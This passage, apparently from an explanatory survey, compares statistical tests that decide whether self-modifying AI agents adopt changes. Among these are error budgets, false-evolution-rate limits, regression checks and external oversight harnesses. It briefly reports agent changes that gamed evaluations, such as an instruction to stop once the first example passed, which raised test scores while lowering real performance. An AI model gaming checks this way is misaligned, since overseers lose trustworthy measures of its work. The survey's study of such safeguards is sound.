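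A second set of experiments planted no improvement and let the agents answer with some randomness, as deployed agents often do. Over three runs with each model, the greedy rule adopted between 13 and 21 changes per run, and the audit classed 72% to 100% of them as false. The smallest model lost about 5 points of accuracy, but the largest lost nothing despite adopting 13 useless changes. Over its three runs with each model, PACE adopted one change in total with each of the two smaller models and none with the largest. Both changes were false, because the reported false rate of 33% for the smaller models must be an average over runs, as a single change is either false or not.

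An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE in both sets of experiments. So most of the improvement over the greedy rule seems to come from requiring strong paired evidence, whether or not the test uses betting. Betting added the ability to stop early. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, PACE used 1,712 task evaluations, while the greedy rule used 2,080.

Removing the planted instruction was also an easy improvement to detect. A gain of 57 points means about 23 more solved tasks out of 40, and eight straight wins are enough for detection. PACE still detected the improvement when ZayxShawn varied α from 0.01 to 0.10 and the number of development tasks from 20 to 80, but the gain was much larger than PACE needed.

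A run with a milder planted fault was a harder test. Removing that fault raised the score by about 18 points, or seven tasks out of 40. Seven wins without a loss are not quite enough for PACE to adopt a change, so it could adopt this one only when the tasks it had drawn showed a larger lead. PACE ended with an average gain of 14 points and no false acceptances, while the greedy rule gained the full 18 even though 17% of its changes were harmful.

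These experiments cover only prompt edits, one family of small models and one proposer. The audit's 120 tasks are too few to reliably distinguish a slight improvement from a useless change. The 5% limit also assumes that past results on the 40 tasks have not shaped the candidate, and ZayxShawn says the theorem doesn't cover reusing the tasks in this way. The limit applies to each candidate separately, so the chance of at least one false acceptance grows as a system tests more candidates.

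### A wider comparison

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared PACE with the greedy rule on more capable models. The agents could change their reasoning steps, memory and workflow as well as their prompts. Two models were each tested on two sets of questions about texts and one set of programming problems. Each rule had five runs of 30 rounds in each of these six settings.

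Between 35% and 65% of the greedy rule's adoptions were false. PACE's false rate was zero in five settings and 7% in the sixth, but it adopted only 4% to 16% of the candidates that were truly better, compared with 38% to 60% for the greedy rule. The greedy rule ended with the larger gain in four of the six settings, but its average was only slightly higher, at 23.6 points compared with 22.4 for PACE. PACE probably missed mostly small improvements, since large ones are easier to detect.

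The greedy rule's results were less steady along the way. In one setting, its agents fell on average 8.5 points below a level they had already reached, while PACE's largest average fall was 0.06 points. Such drops matter little if the system can return to its best version, but more if it must use the current one.

Gao and colleagues also offer a correction for reused tasks. Designers choose an upper limit for how much a task's past use can inflate a candidate's score, and the candidate must then do correspondingly better whenever the test draws tasks from a pool that includes used ones. In one setting, their acceptance rule had a false acceptance rate of 23% without the correction and 0% with a limit of 6 points. The final gain was highest with a limit of 2 points. The guarantee holds only if the chosen limit is high enough, and they have no method for finding the right value from data.

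How strict the test should be therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. When real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one does more harm than adopting a bad change, ZayxShawn advises against PACE's usual settings and suggests a higher α or more test tasks. For example, raising α to 20% lowers the threshold from 20 to 5, so four straight wins are enough to adopt a candidate.

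## How can the risk be limited over a long series of changes?

A self-modifying system can test hundreds of candidates, so even a small error rate per test can lead to many wrong acceptances. If every candidate is exactly as good as the current version and has an independent 5% chance of passing, the system will wrongly accept an average of five in every 100.

| Useless candidates tested | Expected false acceptances | Chance of at least one |
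|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 79% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.4% |

The share of false acceptances among adopted changes can also be far above 5%. Suppose a system tests 100 candidates, of which only 10 are better than the current version. If the test adopts 35% of the better ones and 5% of the rest, the system adopts on average 3.5 better changes and 4.5 others, so more than half of the adopted changes are false acceptances.

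Two of the guarantees described earlier address this problem. One limits the chance of ever making a false acceptance. The other limits the share of bad changes among those adopted, which is weaker but lets the system adopt more improvements.

### One error limit for the whole series

The Statistical Gödel Machine, the method of Wu and colleagues, sets a single limit δ, such as 5%, for the whole series. Each test of a candidate uses up part of this total, which is the system's *error budget*. The method has five steps:

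1. The system proposes candidates and can screen them on development data.
2. It selects one and freezes everything the test depends on: the candidate, the current version, the score, the way of drawing tasks and the test itself.
3. It opens a numbered attempt and permanently records that attempt's error limit, α_k, before seeing any results.
4. It tests both versions on the same newly drawn tasks. If the candidate passes, the system adopts exactly the version it froze. Otherwise it keeps the current version.
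5. It records the outcome. A failed or interrupted attempt still uses up its α_k, and restarting the program does not restart the numbering.

Candidates that fail the screening use none of the budget. One possible schedule is

α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)]

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the limits for the first K attempts add up to δ × K/(K + 1), which is always below δ. With δ = 5%, the limit is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. Designers who know the number of attempts in advance can divide δ equally instead. With 40 attempts, each limit is 0.125%, which is higher than the schedule's limit from the sixth attempt on.

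Let H_k be the event that the kth candidate is no better than the current version, and A_k the event that the system adopts it. Assume that, whatever happened before attempt k, the probability of adopting the candidate if it is no better is at most α_k, and that the α_k add up to at most δ. Then the probability that H_k and A_k both happen for at least one k is at most δ.

1. Take any history up to the start of attempt k. If the candidate is no better, the system adopts it with a probability of at most α_k. If it is better, adopting it is not a false acceptance. Either way, the chance of a false acceptance at this attempt is at most α_k.
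2. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the *union bound*). So the chance of any false acceptance is at most α₁ + α₂ + …, which is at most δ.

The attempts don't have to be independent, and the proposer can learn from all earlier results. If the scoring method stays the same and nothing else changes the system, the probability that its true score never falls is at least 1 − δ.

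The assumption about each test is difficult to meet. It fails if the system tests a candidate on results that have already shaped that candidate. In their image experiment, Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing each candidate before drawing test images at random from a fixed pool. The new draws give valid evidence about the candidate's accuracy on the pool, even if some of the images have appeared before. But a system could learn the peculiarities of the pool and become more accurate on it without becoming more accurate on new images.

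The system also needs evidence about the specific thing it adopts. Testing a trained network on more images can show that this network is better than the old one, but the system would have to repeat the training to show that the learning rate used is better in general.

### How many tests a small improvement needs

The cost of this guarantee depends on the test. A simple one subtracts √(2 log(1/α_k)/n) from the candidate's average lead over n tasks, and adopts the candidate if the result is above zero. If the true gain is μ, this test has a power of at least 1 − β when

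n > (2/μ²) × (√log(1/α_k) + √log(1/β))²

Suppose the candidate solves 5 more tasks in every 100, so μ = 0.05, and the designers want a power of 80%. For the first candidate, α₁ = 0.025 and the formula gives 800 × (1.92 + 1.27)², or about 8,140 pairs of results.

| Error limit | Sufficient number of pairs |
|---|---|
| 5% for every candidate, with no budget | 7,200 |
| First candidate, δ = 5% | 8,140 |
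| Tenth candidate, δ = 5% | 13,080 |
| Hundredth candidate, δ = 5% | 18,160 |

The number of pairs needed grows slowly along the series because it depends on the logarithm of α_k. The size of the gain affects it much more. Detecting a gain of 20 points takes a sixteenth as many pairs, or about 510 for the first candidate.

These numbers are sufficient but often much higher than necessary, because the test allows for the widest possible variation in results. Suppose the two versions get the same result on 85% of tasks, and the candidate does better on 10% and worse on 5%. An ordinary paired test then needs about 470 pairs for the first candidate and 1,030 for the tenth, using a normal approximation.

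### What the budget achieved in experiments

In the numerical-integration experiment described earlier, the program had seven possible levels of precision, and each proposal moved it up or down by one or two levels. Wu and colleagues also tested a rule that allowed a 5% error for each candidate, with no overall budget. Like the rule with a budget, it made no false acceptances. It ended with a slightly higher score (77.68% against 77.66%) and used fewer pairs of results (2,634 against 2,848).

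When the researchers required more accurate answers, even the rule that relied on eight sampled problems made no errors. All three rules then reached 60.96%, and the simplest used less than a third as many tests as the rule with a budget. The experiment supports requiring strong evidence in some settings, but doesn't show that the budget helps.

The budget made more difference in simulations with a mixture of useful, useless and harmful candidates. In four settings, between 3.4% and 4% of runs without a budget had at least one false acceptance, compared with 0.15% to 0.2% of runs with a budget. But nearly all the false acceptances that the budget prevented were of useless changes, not harmful ones. The budget also led to lower final scores and more testing in every setting. Where the largest available gain was 0.10, runs with a budget adopted 0.32 useful changes on average, compared with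 1.30 in runs without one, and ended with about a quarter of the total gain.

Without a budget, the error rate was far lower than the opening table would suggest for runs of 40 rounds. Each run contained only about 12 useless candidates, and the screening removed about two-thirds of them. The test then accepted roughly 1% of the rest, well under its 5% limit.

Wu and colleagues also used the full procedure to train the image classifier described earlier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. After 90 passes through the data, they trained the three candidates in each round for 20 more passes at different learning rates. The system adopted the best candidate of the first round, which had 3,941 wins and 954 losses over 25,000 draws, a lead of 11.9 points. It rejected the best candidate of the second round, which had 401 wins and 405 losses. On separate images, the adopted version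 raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%.

The two attempts used up 3.3 of the budget's 5 percentage points. A 5% limit for each candidate would have led to the same two decisions, and two attempts are too few to estimate how often the procedure makes errors. But a large test can add little time, since each test took about half a minute while the training took more than four hours.

Testing coding agents takes much more processor time. At the rate per task in the Huxley-Gödel Machine experiments mentioned earlier, running both versions on 8,140 tasks would take over 10,000 processor-hours.

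### How an error budget runs out

Because each candidate gets a smaller error limit than the one before, a fixed number of tests eventually becomes too few. Suppose the versions differ on eight tasks in every attempt. A useless candidate wins all eight with a probability of 1/256, or 0.39%. The limit is 0.42% for the third attempt and 0.25% for the fourth, so from the fourth attempt on, winning all eight tasks is not enough for a candidate to be accepted.

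Feng, Emerson and Simon described this loss of power in their 2021 study of medical software. Wu and colleagues prove a more general version for systems that give each attempt its own share of a finite budget. If there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from one attempt can be, the expected number of adoptions over an endless run is finite, so the system will almost certainly stop changing eventually, even if good candidates keep arriving. With 512 results per attempt, however, the theorem's upper limit on adoptions is far too high to predict when this would happen.

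Designers can avoid this by making the tests larger as the series goes on. Under the same schedule, 25 straight wins are enough at the thousandth attempt. Starting a new error budget every month also restores power, but it removes the limit on the total risk across the series. After five monthly budgets of 5%, the chance of at least one false acceptance could be as high as 25%.

### Limiting the share of bad changes

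Gao and colleagues argue that trying to prevent every false acceptance makes a system reject too many improvements. Their method, TRUST, limits the *false evolution rate*, the expected share of adopted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. A loss is unacceptable if the true score falls by at least a chosen tolerance, ε. In their main experiments, ε was 10 percentage points and the limit on the rate, *q*, was 30%.

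TRUST relaxes its test as the system adopts more changes. If the system has adopted *R* changes before round *t*, the error limit for the next candidate is

α_t = c_t × (R + 1)

where c_t is the amount that the round takes from the budget *q*. By default, the system divides the remaining budget equally among the remaining rounds. With *q* = 30% and 30 rounds, each round takes 1 percentage point. The error limit is 1% before the first adoption, 2% after one adoption and 5% after four.

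The proof has three steps:

1. If the system adopts an unacceptable change in round *t*, the final number of adopted changes will be at least R + 1. This bad change therefore makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of the total.
2. The chance of adopting such a change is at most c_t × (R + 1), so the round adds at most c_t to the expected share.
3. The amounts taken from the budget add up to at most *q*.

Adopting any change, even a bad one, relaxes the later tests. A language model also adjusts c_t before each test, giving more of the budget to candidates that look promising. Poor judgements can waste the budget but don't break the guarantee. In one setting, the final score was 44.9% with these adjustments and 43.8% without them, a difference within the variation between runs.

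Each round draws 40 tasks from a pool of 200, so the system soon has to reuse tasks. The correction described in the previous section accounts for this, but the guarantee depends on the assumption that past use of a task inflates an unacceptable candidate's expected lead on it by no more than a set amount, which was 2 points in the main experiments.

In a stress test by Gao and colleagues, a greedy rule used the same 20 tasks both to propose changes and to test them. The measured score rose by up to 24 points, but by the tenth round the score on separate tasks was 2 points lower than at the start. This gap built up over several changes, so each change inflated the score by less than that. Even so, a limit of 2 points may be too low when a system reuses tasks this heavily.

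One change in that test stored a note with the answer to a question about a Lady Gaga remix album. The agent then answered that question correctly when it was repeated. But the agent also retrieved the note for a question about a Korean band's debut album, because both contained the word "album". The note changed which passages the agent read, so it no longer saw a source it needed. On the separate questions, 13 results got worse and none improved.

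### Results and their limits

The previous section's comparison of PACE with the greedy rule also included TRUST. False acceptances here include any adopted change that didn't raise the score on 300 separate tasks, so even small losses count.

| Average over six settings | Greedy | PACE | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptances among adopted changes | 45.59% | 1.11% | 2.78% |
| Truly better candidates adopted | 51% | 8% | 14% |
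| Largest fall during a run (points) | 4.96 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Final gain (points) | 23.6 | 22.4 | 24.8 |

TRUST had a higher final gain than PACE in all six settings and than the greedy rule in four. The drops in its score along the way were tiny. One of the greedy rule's worst changes was an instruction for a programming agent to stop once its program passed the first example in the problem. This raised the score on the 40 test tasks from 60.5% to 64.5%, but lowered it on the separate tasks from 75% to 67%.

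The guarantee explains only a small part of TRUST's low error rate. It would have allowed 30% of the changes to lower the score by 10 points or more. Gao and colleagues also planted weaknesses in the starting agents, including an instruction to answer every question with the first title shown. Removing such a weakness produces a large, easily detected gain, so the same rule might do worse where only small improvements remain.

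They also tested two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine. One adopted no changes and the other adopted three in 30 runs, although both had a generous error budget of 50%. They probably adopted so few mainly because the number of tasks was small. With 40 tasks, the simple test described above requires a lead of 32 points in the first round and 52 in the last. A betting test with the same error limits could accept a candidate after six straight wins in the first round or 14 in the last. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how much improvement an error budget prevents when a system uses a more efficient test.

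### Small losses that each pass the test

A tolerance for small losses lets a system get steadily worse. If a version solves 80% of its tasks and the system adopts ten changes that each lose 3 points, the final version solves only 50%. With a tolerance of 10 points, none of these changes is unacceptable, so the false evolution rate is zero. Feng, Emerson and Simon call this decline *bio-creep*. They studied rules that compare new medical software with already approved versions. These comparisons can reveal a decline that comparisons with only the latest version miss.

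More testing doesn't remove this risk. Gao and colleagues' upper limit on the expected fall in the true score includes a loss of up to the tolerance for each adopted change, and even a perfectly accurate test would allow those losses. The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids them by requiring every candidate to be strictly better.

But without any tolerance, TRUST can become too strict to adopt real improvements. Gao and colleagues varied the tolerance in one of the six settings:

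| Tolerance (points) | False acceptances | Better candidates adopted | Largest fall (points) | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0% | 2% | 0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 0.02 | 11.6 |
| 15 | 58% | 66% | 5.3 | 11.6 |

The sharp change between 10 and 15 points comes from how TRUST's betting test treats ties. The gamblers bet only that the candidate is not worse than the current version by the full tolerance, so each tie slightly raises their wealth. If the two versions tie on all 40 tasks, the gamblers' wealth rises from 1 to about 9 with a tolerance of 10 points, and to about 45 with a tolerance of 15.

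With the default budget, the wealth needed for adoption is 100 at first, 50 after one adoption and 33 after two. A candidate that changes nothing can therefore pass after only two adoptions at 15 points, or after ten at 10 points. The correction for reused tasks raises both numbers of adoptions somewhat.

### An error budget inside a larger agent

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine. The language model stays fixed, and the agent can change the instructions and tools around it. Each change has to pass a test, and the agent records the decision and how much error budget it used.

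An early schedule for the Statistical Gödel Machine required designers to fix the number of tests in advance. Sengupta replaces it with

δ_k = δ₀/[3.39 × k × log²(k + 1)]

where δ₀ is the total budget. The constant makes the limits add up to δ₀ over an endless series. Using 2 in its place would spend 1.69 times the budget. Compared with δ/[k(k + 1)], this schedule gives more to the first candidate and again to those after about the fiftieth, but less to most of those in between.

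Changing an agent can also change the data later used to judge it. For example, an agent that edits files differently will encounter different errors. The test therefore subtracts an allowance that grows with the difference between the two versions' rewards. To set the allowance correctly, designers need to know how strongly the agent's changes affect its data. Sengupta says that the separate statistical results are established, but that no one has proved the error limit still holds when an agent generates its own candidates and data.

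The experiments don't settle the question either. With one language model, the system solved 28 of 52 software problems, compared with 24 for a control in which the added mechanisms did nothing. With another model, it solved 34, compared with 29. Each result comes from a single run. Even if the system solved four problems that the control missed and lost none, a useless change would do that well 6% of the time. For five problems the figure is 3%, which would still fail a first test with a limit of 2.5%.

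The live runs left out the test for changes to the agent's instructions and tools because it took too long, so the higher scores are not evidence that the test or its error budget works.

### Is a correction across candidates worth its cost?

ZayxShawn argues that PACE doesn't need a correction for the number of candidates, because it tests each one separately with a 5% error limit. A version with a correction was so strict that it sometimes missed the one real improvement. But without the correction, the guarantee covers only single decisions, not whole runs, as ZayxShawn accepts and Gao and colleagues point out.

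The experiments mostly support ZayxShawn for short runs. In the simulations by Wu and colleagues, rules without an overall budget gained more than rules with one and made almost no harmful changes. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, the published averages imply that one of PACE's 30 runs contained a false acceptance, compared with two of TRUST's. TRUST adopted more improvements than PACE while correcting for the number of candidates, but it also tolerated losses that PACE's test doesn't allow. In the setting without this tolerance, TRUST adopted nothing.

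In the worked example in the previous section, a useless candidate had a 2% chance of passing PACE's test. A system that tests 40 useless candidates would therefore make about one false acceptance, and one that tests 10,000 would make about 200. Even 200 useless changes may do little harm if the system can easily return to an earlier version. But limiting the risk across the whole series may be worthwhile when one bad change could cause permanent damage, even if the limit makes the system reject some improvements.

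## Can a higher average score hide losses on tasks already mastered?

The tests described so far mostly compare average scores, and an average can rise while a system loses abilities. In one of the earlier comparisons on 40 tasks, the candidate led by six tasks even though it failed ten of the 20 the current version had solved. A *regression* is a loss of performance on tasks a system could do before a change. It matters to anyone who relies on the system for those tasks, regardless of the average.

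A loss in a single run doesn't prove a regression, because agents built on language models give different results from run to run. If an agent solved each of the 40 tasks half the time, an unchanged copy would also show ten losses on average. But real regressions seem common. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites audits of dozens of releases of human-maintained agent software, in which manual tuning often stalled or caused regressions on earlier tasks.

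### Keeping every earlier task

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a very strict rule: adopt a new version only if it can still do everything on a growing list of tasks. His method, PowerPlay, also invents the tasks. It starts with a problem solver, such as a small neural network, and searches for a new task together with a change to the solver. It adopts the change once it has shown three things:

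1. The current solver can't do the new task.
2. The changed solver can.
3. The changed solver can still do every earlier task on the list.

The new task then joins the list and the search starts again. Each task has a procedure for checking whether the solver has succeeded and can include limits on running time and the solver's size. Doing an old task faster therefore counts as a new task.

After *n* adoptions, the solver can do all *n* tasks. If the solver and its environment are deterministic, this guarantee is certain. But it covers only the tasks on the list. A solver can usually do many other tasks that the system has never tested, and a change can destroy those abilities without breaking the rule.

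In a changing environment, the system can't repeat an old task under the same conditions, so PowerPlay feeds the changed solver the inputs recorded during the earlier success and checks that it produces the same actions. This check often takes fewer resources than acting in the world again, but it also rejects a solver that would reach the same goal in a different way.

The third condition takes more work as the list grows. For 67 adoptions, rerunning every earlier task each time would take 2,211 tests, even if the first candidate always passed. Schmidhuber suggests that the system could instead search for a proof that the earlier tasks remain solvable, as a Gödel machine would. A simpler method is to record which parts of the solver each task uses. Suppose task 1 uses parts A and B, task 2 uses B and C, and task 3 uses D. After a change to C, the system needs to retest only task 2, because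 the solver doesn't use C in the other two tasks and will do them exactly as before.

The system can also freeze the solver's old parts and only add new ones, which may use the old parts but can't alter them. In the simplest design, each new task gets its own new code, so earlier tasks stay solvable and don't need retesting. But the solver then has to add code even for a task that its old code could have handled.

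In *First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (2012), Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber tested the method with a neural network that had 1,120 connections and moved a small window over a photograph of the city of Lugano. For each task, the network received a few numbers that identified the task, then moved the window and stopped with a particular pattern in three of its neurons. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, it learned 67 tasks without losing any. The run also produced 273 changes that simplified the network or reduced the number of connections it used.

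Each attempt changed between 1 and 15 connection weights at random, and successful attempts changed 2.9 on average. A typical task used about 600 connections, so changing three weights at random would affect about nine in ten earlier tasks. Recording which tasks use which connections therefore saves much time only when the changes are to rarely used connections. PowerPlay favours such changes because it adopts the first change it can find and check.

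The experiments show that a system can keep adding skills under this rule, but not that the skills are useful. The network invented all its own tasks, and the researchers had not yet tested whether this practice helped it with tasks set by people. Schmidhuber also concedes that PowerPlay may work on easy tasks instead of harder ones, and that new tasks become harder to find as the list grows.

A ban on all losses is hard to apply to agents whose results vary. Suppose an agent has mastered 70 tasks and solves each 98% of the time. An unchanged copy would solve all 70 in a single test run only 24% of the time, so the ban would usually reject it. Recording which parts of the agent each task uses doesn't help when a change alters the agent's basic instructions, because the agent reads those on every task.

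Schmidhuber describes less strict versions of PowerPlay. One adopts a change if the probability of forgetting any earlier solution is below a set limit. Another adopts a change if it lowers the total cost of all tasks so far, so gains on some tasks can again hide losses on others.

### Comparing totals on two sets of tasks

Several recent methods apply looser rules to an agent's *harness*, another name for the scaffold of prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model rewrites its own harness. In each round, the system runs the agent on one set of tasks and groups its failures by cause. The model then proposes several small edits, each meant to fix one cause. The system tests every edit on those tasks and on a separate set whose records the model never sees. It accepts an edit if the agent passes more tasks in at least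 one set and no fewer in the other.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with three models on three benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed before and after, over both sets of tasks.

| Model | Command-line tasks | Software repairs | Tasks across several apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 48.6 → 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 22.5 → 52.2 |
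| GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 52.0 → 55.5 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

Some edits were simple. On the command-line tasks, MiniMax M2.5 added an instruction to create the required output file early and a warning to change its approach after 50 tool calls.

Scores also rose on the separate set in all nine cases. However, the acceptance rule used the same tasks to reject edits that lowered the score, which makes this weaker evidence. Luck in selection could explain a small gain, such as GLM-5's one extra pass in 66 attempts on software repairs. It is a much less likely explanation for the largest gains, such as GLM-5's rise from 41.1% to 77.8% on the separate set of app tasks.

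The rule can still accept regressions because it compares only totals. GLM-5 originally passed 32 of those 66 attempts at software repairs. If an edit made it fail ten of those 32 and pass ten that it had failed, the total would stay the same, and one extra pass on the other set would be enough for acceptance. The rule can also accept edits that have no effect. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the rule would accept such an edit about 28% of the time on the two sets of software repairs.

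When several edits pass in the same round, the published algorithm merges them into the next harness without first testing the combination, so edits that passed individually can still conflict.

### Fixing one failure and breaking something else

Checking individual cases can reveal losses that total scores hide. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes rules for itself after something goes wrong, and software outside its control decides which rules to keep. Where possible, the software tests a new rule by replaying up to three recorded failures and up to two protected cases, which are earlier sessions that did well on at least one measure, such as completing the task or choosing the right tools.

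All scores run from 0 to 1. To pass, a rule must raise the score it targets by at least 0.05 in one or more of the failures, and no score in any replayed session may fall by 0.05 or more.

These replays led to 383 rejections. Of the rejected rules, 172 had not fixed the failure that prompted them. The other 211 had fixed it but damaged something that previously worked, and a method that checked only the original failure would have kept them. Another 420 rules passed, so about a third of the rules that fixed their target did measurable damage elsewhere.

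That share could be too low or too high. With at most two protected cases per test, the software probably missed some damage. But an agent's scores vary between runs, so some of the drops it found may have been due to chance. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would have given the same result.

On one of the three benchmarks, replaying a session would have meant rebuilding its whole environment, so the software instead checked whether the original failure became rarer over the next three sessions. This check used no protected cases, and it rejected no rules in the four runs on this benchmark.

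Agents with the self-healing harness scored higher on task completion than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, but the gain was statistically clear in only two. In the larger of those two comparisons, which had 166 tasks, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The experiments didn't include agents that kept every rule they wrote, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from testing the rules. The harness also increased total spending by 72% and made runs 1.7 to 7 times as long.

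### When approved rules add up to a decline

Approving each rule separately doesn't ensure that the rules work well together. In one run of 168 tasks, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna with the harness scored 0.017 higher than the agent without it over the first quarter of the tasks, but 0.016 lower over the last quarter. By then, the number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70, and the agent with the harness was reading 2.5 times as much text per turn as the one without it.

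Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the growing number of rules may have distracted the agent, or that some rules conflicted. Small losses that each passed the test may also have added up, as in the bio-creep described earlier. But the decline could also be partly luck. The run was one of five with enough data to examine, and at least one of five would show a trend this strong by chance about 10% of the time. In another run, the rules grew from 10 to 47 without a similar decline.

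The harness also retests all the active rules together as a safeguard, but this check was poorly suited to detecting the problem. It replays only recorded failures and reacts only when a score in one of them falls by at least 0.05. The average decline was smaller than that and spread across many tasks. Replaying an old session may also fail to reproduce the crowded set of rules that the agent faces in live use.

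### Making gains outweigh the possible losses

A rule can allow some losses and still guarantee a higher average score if the gains outweigh them. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's tasks into those it fails and those it has already mastered. If an agent fails a task 20% of the time, the task counts as 20% failed and 80% mastered.

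Let *Z* be the share of failures, and let *L* be the amount that changes on failed tasks add to the overall score, which runs from 0 to 1. Let δ be the largest average change allowed on mastered tasks, where gains and losses both count as change. In the worst case, all of this change is loss, so

overall change ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*)δ

The candidate is certain to be better if *L* is greater than (1 − *Z*)δ. For example, suppose an agent fails 300 of 1,000 tasks and the allowed average change on the other 700 is 0.05. The agent could then lose up to 35 of those 700, lowering its score by 0.035. Fixing a tenth of the failures adds only 30 tasks, or 0.03, so the candidate could still be worse overall. Fixing a fifth adds 60 tasks and guarantees a net gain of at least 25 tasks.

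In practice, the system has to estimate these quantities from tests. The *two-gate rule* of Cai and colleagues requires a minimum estimated gain on failed tasks and caps the estimated change on mastered ones. It also requires the gain to exceed the possible loss after allowing for errors in the estimates. If the error probabilities of all the tests stay within an overall limit, the guaranteed gains from successive changes add up. The system needs fresh test data after adopting each change, because the new version fails different tasks.

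This rule compares the whole candidate with the whole current version on a sample of users' tasks, so it would count any conflicts between accumulated rules that affect those tasks. Tests of a few replayed sessions can miss such conflicts.

The limit on change is an average, so it can hide a severe loss in a small group. For example, the 35 tasks the agent may lose could be all of its spreadsheet tasks. A group that makes up 5% of the mastered tasks can go from always solved to never solved without exceeding an average change of 0.05. A stricter version limits the average change over the worst-affected tenth of mastered tasks. This protects every group at least that large, but it can take about ten times as much data.

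### Why the rule stops approving improvements

The two-gate rule has a ceiling, a score above which it can't approve any further improvement. The ceiling follows from three steps:

1. The score can't exceed 1. If the current score is *J*, fixing failures can add at most 1 − *J*.
2. To approve a candidate, the rule needs this gain to exceed (1 − *Z*)δ plus the total evaluation error, ε.
3. The rule can therefore approve a candidate only if *J* < 1 − (1 − *Z*)δ − ε.

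Suppose the agent in the example improves until it fails only 5% of its tasks, so its score is 0.95. With the same allowed change of 0.05 and a total evaluation error of 0.02, the ceiling is 1 − 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.9325, which the agent already exceeds. Even a candidate that fixed every failure and broke nothing would add only 0.05 to the score, but the rule requires a gain of more than 0.0675.

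Reducing the allowed change to 0.01 would raise the ceiling to 0.9705. But the rule would then reject any candidate with a larger measured change on mastered tasks, even if the change were entirely for the better.

Cai and colleagues propose an alternative, the *measured-margin rule*, which subtracts the candidate's own measured losses instead of the largest loss allowed. It also stops counting gains on mastered tasks against the candidate. Suppose a candidate fixes 60% of the remaining failures, which adds 0.03, and shows no losses on the other tasks. If subtracting 0.02 covers all the errors in the estimates, the guaranteed improvement is 0.01 and the rule approves the candidate. If the candidate instead lost 0.02 on average on the mastered tasks, the rule would subtract another 0.019 and reject it. With matching settings, this rule approves every candidate the two-gate rule approves and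 some others, with the same limit on the probability of error.

### How much testing this takes

The measured-margin rule still needs more tests as the system approaches a perfect score, because the remaining gains become smaller. Cai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of tests needed. They consider a candidate that either raises or lowers the score by half the remaining gap, *u*. If a procedure approves the harmful candidate at most one time in eight and the better one at least half the time, then in the worst case it must run the harmful candidate at least *Z*/(10*u*) times on average.

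With 30% failures and a gap of 0.01, this minimum is only three runs. (The gap can be smaller than the failure rate because a failed task may still earn partial credit.) The result is more informative about how the number of runs needed grows, since the minimum doubles whenever the gap halves. In the testing plan that Cai and colleagues prove sufficient for their example, halving the gap roughly quadruples both the number of failed tasks to test and the number of runs on each, so the total runs on failed tasks increase about sixteenfold.

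Such tests can reject nearly every candidate. In an experiment with Python data-science problems, Cai and colleagues generated 288 candidates, and only two passed a strict validation test on 48 tasks. On 56 other tasks, the averages for about a third of the candidates met the same targets. Random variation probably helped some of them, so the test did not necessarily miss that many improvements.

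The targets were a gain of at least 0.05 from failed tasks and an average change of no more than 0.50 on mastered ones. Meeting them would guarantee a better overall score only for an agent that failed more than 90% of its tasks. Such a high allowance may have been necessary because scores also vary randomly. If an unchanged agent solves a task half the time, its success rates in two sets of three runs differ by 0.31 on average.

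Further runs confirmed that the system had rejected one candidate that was an improvement. During validation, the estimated gain from failed tasks was 0.146, but with only 48 tasks, the lower confidence limit was 0.038, below the required 0.05. On the 56 other tasks, the candidate raised the overall score by at least 0.056, with 95% confidence.

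## Can dividing computing time by performance replace undoing changes?

*Fitness monotonic execution* (FME) stores many versions of a system and gives more running time to those that collect more reward, whereas most of the methods described so far keep one version and drop another. A harmful change doesn't need undoing under FME, because the version from before the change is still stored and will usually get more time than the damaged one. However, FME doesn't certify individual changes, and it protects the system only if a bad version can't harm anything the others depend on.

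### A network that changes all its own weights

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) wanted a system that improves without a human-written learning rule. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* describes the neural network they used, which changes all its own weights while it runs. They adapted its mechanism from *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022).

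A layer has far more weights than outputs. With 32 inputs and 32 outputs, for example, it has 1,024 weights. To change them all at once, each layer produces two extra lists of numbers at every step, a key *k* and a query, along with learning rates β. Let *v*ₖ be the layer's response to the key and *v*_q its response to the query. Leaving out some functions that keep the numbers within a fixed range, the weights *W* change by

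*W* ← *W* + β(*v*_q − *v*ₖ) ⊗ *k*

where ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. The change moves the layer's response to the key towards its response to the query. Because *W* also produces the keys, queries and learning rates, each change affects how the network makes later ones.

FME repeats a short loop:

1. Start with a set that contains one network with random weights.
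2. Choose a version from the set, with a probability that rises with its average reward per step.
3. Run it for 1,000 steps, during which it acts, collects reward and changes its weights.
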